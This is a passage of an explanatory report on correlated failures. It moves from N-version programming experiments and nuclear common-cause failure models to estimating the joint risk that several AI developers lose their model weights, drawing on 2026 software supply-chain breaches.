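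Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

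Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on the published failure counts, about 127 such tests in a million would be expected if the programs failed independently. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives a 98.1165% chance that no program fails on a given test, so at least one would fail on about 18,835 tests in a million. Exactly one would fail on about 18,708 of these, leaving about 127 on which two or more fail. Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* also gives 127.

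The observed number of tests with at least one failure is 16,461. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times in total, including 3,756 failures in the 1,255 tests where more than one program failed. The other 15,206 failures each occurred alone in a test, so the number of tests is 15,206 plus 1,255.

| Tests out of a million with | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | about 18,835 | 16,461 |
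| Two or more failures | about 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more failures | about 0.45 | 704 |

In the data, assuming independence overstates the number of tests with at least one failure by about 14% and understates the number with two or more by a factor of ten. For three or more, the factor is about 1,500. The all-fail formula remains untested because six of the 27 programs never failed.

Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the observed and expected counts with a z-statistic, which divides that gap by the variation expected from chance. With an expected count of about 127 tests, chance variation is around 11 tests, and the excess is about 100 times that. They reported z = 100.51 (the published counts give 100.2), and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level is 2.33. This leaves no real doubt that these programs failed together more often than independence predicts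 on tests of this kind. It doesn't show that other programs would do the same, since all million tests concerned a single problem.

The correlation coefficient can be badly misleading, as one pair of programs shows. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on every test that version 8 failed. If the failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 shared failures. The actual number, 323, is about a thousand times higher, but the correlation is only 0.59, the highest value possible with these two failure rates.

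Voting still helped. A single program failed on 702 tests on average. The counts imply that a majority vote among three programs would fail on about 37, averaged over all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently, that average would have been about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

Much of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had helped develop N-version programming, and from his former students. They blamed a casual programming process, student programmers, too little testing, and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study with six programming languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

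Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by one of the critics. They admitted the comparison might be unfair, because the earlier experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience still wrote faults whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.

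Their best reply was that independence is a property of failures, and the six-language study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Programs with the same fault may seldom fail together. In the 1986 experiment, four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Other faults looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same tests. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which had one of the critics on the team, also rejected independence.

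That NASA result makes it hard to blame the finding on one class of students. The size of the effect is more doubtful, because the missile problem may exaggerate it. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the specification contains many OR operations, which give "true" if any input is true. If a program wrongly calculates one input as false, the error has no effect unless all the other inputs are false. Unrelated errors in two programs can therefore show up on the same tests. If the other inputs are all false on 10% of tests, coincident failures are ten times as frequent as the product of the failure rates. Bishop thought that this could raise coincident failures in the missile problem by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that the problem might be "something of a 'worst case'" for the effect.

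Masking of this kind could account for much of the tenfold excess, though not easily for versions 8 and 20. Dependence also has other sources. Bishop reports that little masking was possible in the NASA problem, yet voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate only fourfold, largely because programmers had misunderstood the same parts of the specification or the problem.

Programs can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of tests are hard, every program independently fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program fails on 0.1% of all tests. Two programs fail together on 0.01%, a hundred times the product of their failure rates. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, trace this explanation to a 1985 model by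 Eckhardt and Lee. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to groups of programmers who find different inputs hard, where the correlation can be negative.

### Repetitions with AI-written programs

Language models have made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents from five tool families, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

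Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed, a higher proportion than among the students' programs, but the faulty ones were very similar. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 pairs of programs from different tools, both failed on exactly the same tests. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The expected failure rates imply that voting would have reduced it to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently.

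A broader study suggests that failures are also correlated outside the missile problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts, rising to 72% on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, or 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The study left out the largest models, and its baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the excess shared failures may come from differences in difficulty.

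Almeida and colleagues paired old programs written by people with programs written by language models on three problems. Failures mostly overlapped, but on one problem they found a rarer result: some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts. On 3,725 of that problem's 5,000 tests, the human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while those from commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Diversity helped most when the two sources tended to fail on different tests.

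### From program faults to organisations under attack

Students at one university had no contact with those at the other, yet their programs still failed on some of the same tests. So an assessor can't assume that two developers will fail independently just because they share no staff and don't communicate. Security engineers who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same weakness. The results for AI-written programs apply more directly if several developers use similar models to write their access controls, although a wrong answer on a random test is not the same as a flaw that a thief can exploit.

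Attackers differ from random tests in ways that could raise or lower dependence. The tests didn't build on earlier successes, every program was given every test, and the programs stayed the same throughout. A thief who breaks into one developer can try the same method on the next. On the other hand, an attacker may never try some of the developers, and organisations repair weaknesses between attacks.

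The length of the period matters too. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million tests corresponded to about 20 years of operation. The four programs with the cosine fault almost never failed on the same test, but each failed at least 71 times per million tests, so each would almost certainly have failed at least once in any given year. Programs that rarely fail on the same input can therefore all fail in the same year, which is the period that matters for the five developers.

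The size of the effect among the programs can't carry over to developers. Versions 8 and 20 failed together a thousand times more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, which was possible only because both failed so rarely. If two developers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail can't exceed 10%, which is ten times the 1% that multiplication gives. For five such developers, the chance of two or more failures is 8.1% if they fail independently and at most 25% if they don't. That is about a threefold increase, so the tenfold excess across the 27 programs would also be impossible. Any estimate of how much a theft at A should raise the risk for B has to come from evidence about the developers themselves, beginning with what could make both of them fail.

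## Common causes and how they enter the calculation

Nuclear engineers have studied causes of this kind since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered them in its reactor safety study. A reactor has several pumps or diesel generators for the same job so that the plant can survive the loss of one, but the spares are useless if a single event disables them all. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, modern risk studies define a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause within the period under study. The components don't have to fail at the same moment. If a thief uses one software flaw to steal from developer A in March and developer B in October, the flaw is a common cause of both thefts in a study covering that year.

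### Root causes and coupling factors

The NRC's 1998 guide to modelling these failures, NUREG/CR-5485, separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component fails. The coupling factor is what several components share that exposes them to that cause. Suppose a technician follows a faulty procedure and sets two valves wrongly, so that neither opens when the plant needs it. The root cause is the error in the procedure, and the coupling factor is that both valves have the same procedure. If each valve had its own procedure, with the same chance of an error, each would be as likely to fail as before, but one error could no longer disable both.

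Fixing a shared flaw and diversifying software change different probabilities. Suppose five developers use the same login software, and each has a 10% marginal probability of losing its weights. If the software's maker fixes a flaw, that probability falls for every developer. If the developers instead switch to five different products with just as many flaws, each marginal probability stays at 10%, but no single flaw exposes all five. Switching therefore makes it less likely that all five lose their weights and more likely that at least one does.

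The root cause of a failure can be difficult to find. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an NRC example in which humid air stops a pump. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly. Failure databases usually record the cause that is easiest to identify, here the humidity. But the risk to a second pump depends on which cause an analyst considers. Humid air threatens only the pumps in that room, whereas careless sealing threatens every cabinet that the same staff maintain.

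### Known dependencies and the remainder

Risk analysts explicitly model the dependencies they know about and use a parameter for the rest. If two pumps run on one power supply, the supply appears in the model as a separate item whose failure stops both. The parameter covers influences that nobody has modelled, such as a poor maintenance programme. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, recommend the same division for digital control systems. They would explicitly model the equipment that depends on a control system, and distinguish its failure from the joint failure of redundant copies of the system.

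Suppose an assessor estimates a 2% annual chance that an intruder will use a shared login provider to steal the weights of all five developers. The assessor should enter this 2% as a separate item. If the assessor puts the total annual chance of a common cause hitting all five at 5%, unidentified causes account for about the other 3%.

If the 5% came from records that already included breaches of suppliers, including the provider's 2% separately would count those breaches twice and raise the total to 6.9%. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a similar error in the agency's plant models, some of which put the same diesel generators in several overlapping groups.

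### The beta factor

The simplest model divides each organisation's risk between its own causes and a shock that makes every organisation fail. The beta factor, β, is the share that comes from the shock. If each organisation has marginal probability p, the shock has probability c = βp. An organisation avoids failure only if it avoids both the shock and its own causes. If its own causes have probability q, then:

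1 − p = (1 − c)(1 − q)

Suppose half of each developer's 10% risk comes from the shock, so β is 0.5 and c is 5%. The formula gives q = 1 − 0.9/0.95, or 5.26%. This is slightly more than 5% because a developer's own causes add to its risk only in the 95% of years without a shock. They therefore add 95% of 5.26%, which is 5%.

The joint estimates follow in three steps:

- Nobody fails if there is no shock and all five developers avoid their own causes. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.9474⁵, or 72.5%, which leaves a 27.5% chance of at least one theft.
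- Two or more fail if there is a shock (5%) or if, in a year without one, at least two developers fail from their own causes (0.95 × 2.5%, or 2.4%). The total is 7.4%.
- All five fail in 5.0% of years. The shock accounts for almost all of this, since the chance of five separate thefts in a year without a shock is less than one in a million.

The next table varies the shock while holding every marginal at 10%.

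| Probability of a shock that hits all five | At least one fails | Two or more | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independence) | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 38.5% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

As the common shock becomes more likely, the chance of two or more thefts falls and then rises. Exactly two developers fail in 7.3% of years under independence, but in only 2.2% with a 5% shock, because each developer's own causes are then weaker. That fall slightly outweighs the extra years in which all five fail. The chance of two or more thefts reaches its minimum of about 7.3% at a shock probability of 4%, and returns to its value under independence at about 7.5%. An insurer that pays out only from the second theft onwards therefore can't tell whether independence overstates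 or understates its risk just from knowing that a common cause exists.

A shock with a 1% probability makes the chance that all five fail a thousand times higher, but lowers the chance of at least one theft by only 2.5 percentage points. In this model, estimating the chance that all five fail therefore amounts to estimating the probability of the shock.

### Mistakes with the beta factor

An assessor might leave each developer's own causes at 10% and add the 5% shock on top. Each marginal then rises to 14.5%, and the chance of at least one theft rises to 43.9% instead of falling to 27.5%. This is correct if the 10% left out the shock, for example because the assessor has only just learned of a shared weakness, but wrong if the 10% already included every way of losing the weights. Before using any common-cause model, the assessor has to find out what the experts included in their marginals.

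Unequal marginals cause another problem. The NRC notes that the standard models assume equally reliable components. With developers at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%, a shock that always hits all five can't have a probability above 2%. A 1% shock would account for half of the safest developer's risk but only a twentieth of the riskiest one's, so no single β fits them all. The shock probability still works:

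P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) / (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

For these five organisations, a shared shock with a 1% probability lowers the chance of at least one theft from 41.8% to 39.4%. It raises the chance of theft from all five from about one in 400,000 to one in 100.

When β is uncertain, no single value is cautious for both the all-fail probability and the chance of at least one theft. For the developers, β = 1 gives the highest possible all-fail probability but also the lowest possible chance of at least one theft. Banking rules used an equivalent default. Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, explains that under Basel II a bank had to add up the capital for separate groups of risks if it could not validate its assumptions about their correlation, which amounts to assuming perfect positive dependence. That default is cautious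 for a bank that fears many large losses in one year.

### Causes that hit only some organisations

The binomial failure rate model can represent a common cause that makes only three of five organisations fail, which the beta factor model cannot. In the binomial model, a shock occurs with some probability, and each organisation exposed to it then fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Engineers often add a separate "lethal" shock that always makes every organisation fail.

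Suppose a serious flaw in shared software has a 10% chance of appearing in a year, and each developer that uses the software then has a 50% chance of losing its weights through the flaw. The flaw gives each developer a 5% risk, the same as the shock in the earlier example, and each developer's risk from its own causes is again 5.26%. In a year with the flaw, a developer avoids theft with probability 0.5 × 0.9474, so its chance of theft is 52.6%. All five developers lose their weights in about 4% of such years (0.526⁵), or 0.4% of all years, compared with 5.0% in the beta-factor calculation.

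The Marshall–Olkin model, which Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, has a separate shock for every possible group of organisations. Five organisations form 31 groups: five single organisations, ten pairs, ten trios, five groups of four and one group of all five. Each group's shock arrives at its own constant rate, and an organisation fails at the first shock to any group it belongs to. Its probability of not failing during the year is e raised to minus the sum of the annual rates for those groups.

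Nobody could estimate 31 rates for AI developers, but an assessor can set most of them to zero. Suppose A, B and C use one product, D and E use another, and each product has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that exposes all its users. Each 5% converts to a rate of 0.051 a year. Common causes can then expose all five developers only if both products fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.25%.

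In every row of the table below except the top one, common causes account for half of each developer's 10%.

| Common cause | At least one fails | Two or more | Three or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 5% shock that hits all five | 27.5% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% shock, each fails with probability 50% | 31.1% | 10.7% | 5.6% | 0.40% |
| 20% shock, each fails with probability 25% | 35.3% | 11.0% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
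| 5% shock to A, B and C, and another to D and E | 31.1% | 12.0% | 5.8% | 0.26% |

Joint risk depends as much on how many developers a shared cause reaches as on how much of each developer's risk it explains. In these examples, half of each developer's risk is shared, yet the probability that all five fail ranges from 0.04% to 5.0%. Two or more thefts are more likely than under independence when the cause hits only some developers, and less likely when it hits all five.

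In all four rows with a common cause, the probability of at least one theft is lower than under independence, and the probability of five thefts is higher. The models produce this pattern because failures that result from independent shocks are always associated, in the engineers' sense. An assessor who expects a theft at A to make B safer therefore needs a different model.

### Alpha factors

To estimate how many components a cause reaches, nuclear analysts count past events. For a group of m components, let n₁ be the number of events in which one component failed, n₂ the number in which two failed, and so on. As Ma and colleagues define it, the alpha factor for k components is the share of events in which exactly k failed:

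αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Alpha factors are easy to confuse with β, but they are shares of events, whereas β is a share of each developer's risk. In the developers' example with a 5% shock, a century would bring on average five shocks and, in the other years, 25 thefts from developers' own causes. Of these 30 events, 25 affect one developer and five affect all five, so α₁ is 25/30, or 83%, and α₅ is 5/30, or 17%. The shock still accounts for half of each developer's risk, so β is 50%, because each shock counts as one event but causes five thefts.

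To convert, the analyst weights each alpha factor by the number of victims. The share of an organisation's failures that comes from events with k victims is kαₖ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ), which here gives 50% for k = 5. An analyst who mistook the 17% for β would set the shock at 1.7% and estimate the chance of losing all five models at a third of its correct value.

### What the nuclear record contains

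Ma and colleagues report estimates from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory's database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, α₂ is 1.07%, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. The figure varies by cause and is 1.52% for design faults, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes such as debris or abnormal temperatures.

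The pattern is similar across other equipment. Before analysts add a component's own data, their starting estimates are two to three times higher for environmental causes than for all causes together, and about 50% lower for faults inside the component, such as wear.

Extreme conditions have a much stronger effect. Wishart and colleagues, who work for an electricity-industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, report an α₂ of 0.219 for extreme environmental stress, compared with 0.0205 for all causes. After conversion, this means that when a given component fails under extreme conditions, the other also fails in about 36% of cases, compared with 4% for all causes. They argue that a model should represent these events explicitly instead of including them in a parameter, because the failures follow from a known event. For example, if debris blocks a plant's water intake and the pumps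 fail, the model should include both the debris and its consequences.

The data are also getting sparser. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, a fall from 32.8 to 3.3 a year. Events that disabled every component in a group fell from 25 to two. This is probably good news for the plants, but it doesn't prove that coupling has weakened. An alpha factor is a ratio, so it would stay the same if failures of single components fell just as fast. Ma and colleagues see the fall mainly as a statistical problem and expect to need new estimation methods.

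Splitting so few events by cause leaves very few in each category. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates had an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. They would discard these estimates and ask experts instead.

They also found a likely bias in the records. Failures with an unknown cause included two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures (some events count as fractions). One explanation they offer is that analysts spend more time investigating the causes of joint failures. Security records may well have the same bias, since investigators have more reason to look for a shared supplier when two companies lose data than when one does.

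### From one reactor to the next

Nearly all these figures describe components inside one reactor unit, but the developers are more like separate units. Some plant models applied the same alpha factors to generators in two units at one site, and the NRC suspected that this overstated the risk. Its staff searched 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found ten cases in which similar components at neighbouring units had failed close together in time.

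As a temporary measure, the NRC advised analysts to multiply the alpha factors for two or more failures by 0.1 when a group spans several units. In its example of four diesel generators, the probability that all four fail drops from 46 to 4.6 in a million. The factor of 0.1 is a judgement, and the NRC tells analysts to test how much their results depend on it. The NRC's search would have missed cases where one generator failed at each unit, because neither unit alone would have had a common-cause event to record. Idaho National Laboratory is preparing better estimates, but Ma and colleagues had no results to report in July 2026.

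Six of the ten cross-unit events involved water strainers, which keep debris out of cooling systems. Of the five common-cause events in which strainers let debris through, two affected more than one unit. The NRC says that coupling between units could be as strong as within one when ice or marine life clogs the water supply. International data show that cross-unit events also happen outside the US. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) examined failures at several units of the same site, and the ICDE Project's *Project introduction* gives their number as 87. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of events that stayed within one unit.

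### Applying this to organisations

An assessor can't calculate alpha factors for AI developers because there are no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to count. Every n is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Using a nuclear alpha factor instead doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which one the assessor chooses. If two developers each have a 10% chance of failure, the chance that both fail is 1% under independence, 1.3% with the nuclear alpha factor for all causes, and 4.0% with the one for extreme environmental stress.

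Developers' security also varies more in design than a plant's pumps do. The NRC puts two kinds of diesel generator in separate groups if they differ enough to need separate reliability data. It admits that this understates the risk, since both kinds may still share maintenance practices and an environment.

Nuclear plant owners often argue that a failure was independent because the other equipment has different parts. The NRC replies that they tend to overlook the organisational weakness behind the failure. Similarly, security failures at two developers with different server software could still have a common cause if both give too many employees access to the model weights.

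The NRC also does not count a successful test of the other equipment as evidence against a common cause. That rule makes sense for its purpose, which is judging how serious a past lapse could have been, but it would be a poor rule for a forecast. If A loses its weights through a flaw and a competent test shows that B doesn't have that flaw, the assessor should lower the estimate of B's risk.

The hardest assumption to transfer from equipment failure to theft is that shocks are not targeted. Humid air affects pumps regardless of their value or whether a failure would alert staff. A thief who finds the same flaw at all five developers can choose to rob one and keep the method secret, or rob all five before anyone repairs it.

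This undermines the binomial model in particular. The flaw with a 10% annual chance of appearing gives each developer a 50% chance of theft if it appears. The model treats the five outcomes as independent once the flaw has appeared, and puts the chance of five thefts at 0.4%. But if the thief makes a single decision, with even odds, to rob everyone or no one, the flaw becomes a 5% shock that hits all five, and the chance of five thefts is 5.0%. Each developer's risk is 10% in both cases, so the assessor could not tell from past incidents at single developers which case applies.

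Attackers may also look for flaws that would open many targets at once, so a product could attract more attacks because it is widely used. In that case, changing the coupling factor would also change the marginals, meaning each organisation's own probability of failure. By contrast, installing more identical pumps in a plant does not make damaging weather more likely.

The NRC's finding about neighbouring units therefore gives only limited reassurance. Reactors at one site often share an owner, maintenance practices and cooling water, yet coupling between them appears much weaker than coupling within a unit. Separate companies have less in common, which is a reason to expect even weaker coupling. However, the strongest links between reactors came from their shared environment, and a capable attacker can reach several companies, much as debris in shared cooling water can reach several reactors.

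If the NRC's factor of 0.1 did apply to the five developers, the chance of the common shock would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one theft would rise from 27.5% to 39.8%, close to its value if thefts were independent, but the chance of losing all five would still be 500 times its value under independence. Whether even 0.5% is reasonable depends on whether any single product, service or group of people gives access to the weights of all five.

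## Suppliers, software, staff and assessors in common

One software attack in May 2026 reached both OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Two months earlier, hackers broke into Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Neither attack is known to have led to the theft of model weights. The table lists the main coupling factors between AI developers. These factors differ in what a thief gains and how many developers one compromise exposes.

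| What developers share | What a compromise reaches first | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data supplier | Data and instructions that clients gave the supplier | Clients whose material the supplier held |
| Open-source software | Passwords and files on computers that installed it | Whoever installed the malicious version |
| Cloud host | Weights stored or running there | One client if a thief steals its keys; possibly all if the host's own controls fail |
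| Chips | Weights in memory, for an intruder already on the machine | Any user of that chip whose machines the intruder can enter |
| Cryptographic standard | Encrypted connections and software signatures | Potentially everyone |
| Contractors and former staff | Whatever their accounts or knowledge cover | Usually one developer, sometimes several |
| Assessor | Whatever the access agreement allows | The developers it assesses |

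### How the attack reached Mercor

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. On 19 March 2026 someone used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it, according to an Aqua Security advisory cited by TechInformed. The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy automatically on their own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that the developers had not specified which version of Trivy to use. They had also kept the passwords for publishing LiteLLM where any step of the automated process could read them, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious Trivy took the passwords.

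The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Both versions collected passwords and cloud access keys from the computers that installed them. In one version, the malicious code could run whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

The LiteLLM attack happened on 24 March, although The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* both give 27 March. Dholakia and Jaff put the first malicious upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. The error may come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which gives 27 March as the date of its last revision.

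The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for about 40 minutes. The Next Web puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, or about 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, though many of those would be repeated automated downloads by the same companies. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines.

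Most LiteLLM users who did not download a new copy that day were unaffected, as were those who had "pinned" the library, meaning they had set their systems to install one particular version. LiteLLM's own cloud service and its official packaged release were also unaffected. The compromise of this shared tool therefore exposed only some of its users, depending largely on how they updated it.

### What the thieves claimed and what Mercor confirmed

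Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), and Google, according to The Next Web. On 30 March Lapsus$, an extortion group, listed Mercor on its leak site and claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. According to Hartman (2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*), Mercor publicly confirmed the breach on 31 March, and the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen login for its private network.

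Mercor published its final findings on 25 June. The next table compares them with the claims.

| Material | What others claimed | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' personal data | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents | The intruder downloaded sensitive data on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers' information | Datasets and details of how several developers train models | A "very limited" effect |
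| Mercor's source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing either way |
| Mercor's employees | No specific claim | No data affected |

The accounts of the personal data are fairly easy to reconcile. A lawsuit filed on 1 April put the number of people affected at more than 40,000, which would be under 1% of Mercor's experts. The exposure of customers' information is harder to judge. Mercor (2026) explained that many customers work on their own platforms instead of Mercor's, and said it had shared specific findings with each of them, but it did not publish those findings. Even a small file could matter to a developer if it described how the developer selects and labels training data.

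Meta responded most strongly. It paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the relationship. Both can be true only if Mercor did not count Meta or Meta left after Mercor's statement.

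The Mercor breach counts as zero failures for the five developers, because failure here means losing weights and nobody has reported that Mercor held any. It held training material and contractors' records, so an assessor interested in training methods might count several failures from one cause. The developers' risks can therefore be strongly dependent for one asset and nearly independent for another, so assessors can't simply apply a correlation estimated from supplier breaches to the loss of weights.

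### The reported link to Claude Mythos

The data from Mercor may have helped outsiders use one of Anthropic's restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws, so that they could strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used the model since the day it was announced. According to the report, one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor.

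Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. It did not name the vendor, so the link to Mercor rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

Even if Bloomberg is right, the group needed the contractor's access as well as the information from Mercor, and it gained use of a model but not a copy of its weights. The case still matters for a joint estimate because information stolen from a supplier can make a later intrusion easier. An assessor who stops considering a supplier breach once the supplier has removed the intruder could miss that effect.

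### Software that several developers install

Suppose all five developers use a package that none of them has pinned, and a malicious version stays online for 40 minutes. If each developer fetches the package once a day, at times unrelated to the others', each has a 2.8% chance of getting the malicious version. The chance that at least one gets it is 13%, and the chance that all five do is about one in 60 million.

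If each developer fetches the package every hour instead, each has a 67% chance of getting the malicious version, and the chance that all five get it is 13%. A company that runs thousands of automated builds a day would almost certainly get the malicious version. These figures cover only the installation of the package. A thief would still have to get from the infected computer to the weights.

The attack in May 2026 suggests that the first of those two steps need not lead to the second. Attackers compromised TanStack, a set of open-source software packages, as part of a wider campaign. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. Mistral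 (2026) found one affected developer's device and no impact on its infrastructure.

At Mistral, though, the malware also led to malicious releases of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Some of these releases didn't work, but one collected credentials from Linux computers. A developer hit by an attack on shared software can therefore pass it on to other organisations.

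OpenAI had already dealt with a similar attack, in which a malicious version of the software library Axios ran on 31 March in the process that certifies OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the signing certificate, but replaced it anyway (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026). It blamed a configuration that neither pinned the software nor set a minimum age for new packages.

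After that incident, OpenAI began to introduce a minimum package age, which stops a computer from installing a package until it has been public for a set time. The two devices affected in May did not have the new settings yet. A list of the software a company uses would not have identified those devices, because exposure varied between computers within the company.

Requiring packages to be at least a day old before installation would have protected developers from the malicious LiteLLM release, which was available for 40 minutes. This rule works only if someone else discovers the malware during the wait. If every user waited the same time and nobody inspected new packages, the malware would reach them all when the wait ended.

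The Axios attack may also share a cause with the earlier ones. Hartman reports that Google and Elastic, a security company, attribute it to a suspected North Korean group rather than TeamPCP. But nobody had established how that group got the password-like token it used to publish the package, and TeamPCP's malware collects tokens of this type. If TeamPCP stole this token, the attacks share a cause, and an assessor would be wrong to treat them as independent just because unconnected groups carried them out.

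### Cloud hosts and chips

Cloud hosts have much more direct access to the weights, because they store them and run the models. The joint estimate depends on whether a thief steals one customer's keys or defeats the host's own controls.

TeamPCP seems mostly to have broken into individual customers' cloud accounts with stolen keys. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found the group testing these keys and beginning to explore the accounts within 24 hours. Each key opened the account of the customer it was stolen from, so a customer that replaced its keys in time could escape. Hartman cites a finding by Flare, another security company, that 61% of the servers the group had compromised were on Microsoft's cloud and 36% on Amazon's. Those percentages could suggest a weakness in the two hosts, but Wiz's findings point to the stolen keys instead.

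The Fireworks breach is closer to a failure of the host, because the intruder used the company's own credentials. Even so, the intruder reached only a limited set of customers' accounts.

Keeping copies of weights with several hosts protects developers against outages, but it can increase their joint risk of theft without their noticing. Suppose each of two hosts has a 1% annual chance of a failure that exposes every customer's weights, and the two fail independently. If A, B and C use one host while D and E use the other, each developer has a 1% annual risk from hosting, and the chance that all five are exposed in the same year is 0.01%. If all five store weights with both hosts, a failure at either host exposes all of them, so each developer's risk and the chance that all five are exposed both rise to about 2%.

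Developers that use the same chips share any flaws in them. A flaw in a processor or its control software usually helps an intruder who can already run programs on the machine, for example by letting them read another program's memory. A model's weights have to be in memory while it runs, so such a flaw could expose them. But the intruder would still need a way into each developer's machines. An assessor should therefore treat a shared chip flaw as raising the chance that an intrusion ends in theft, not as a single event that causes theft from every developer at once.

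### Cryptographic standards

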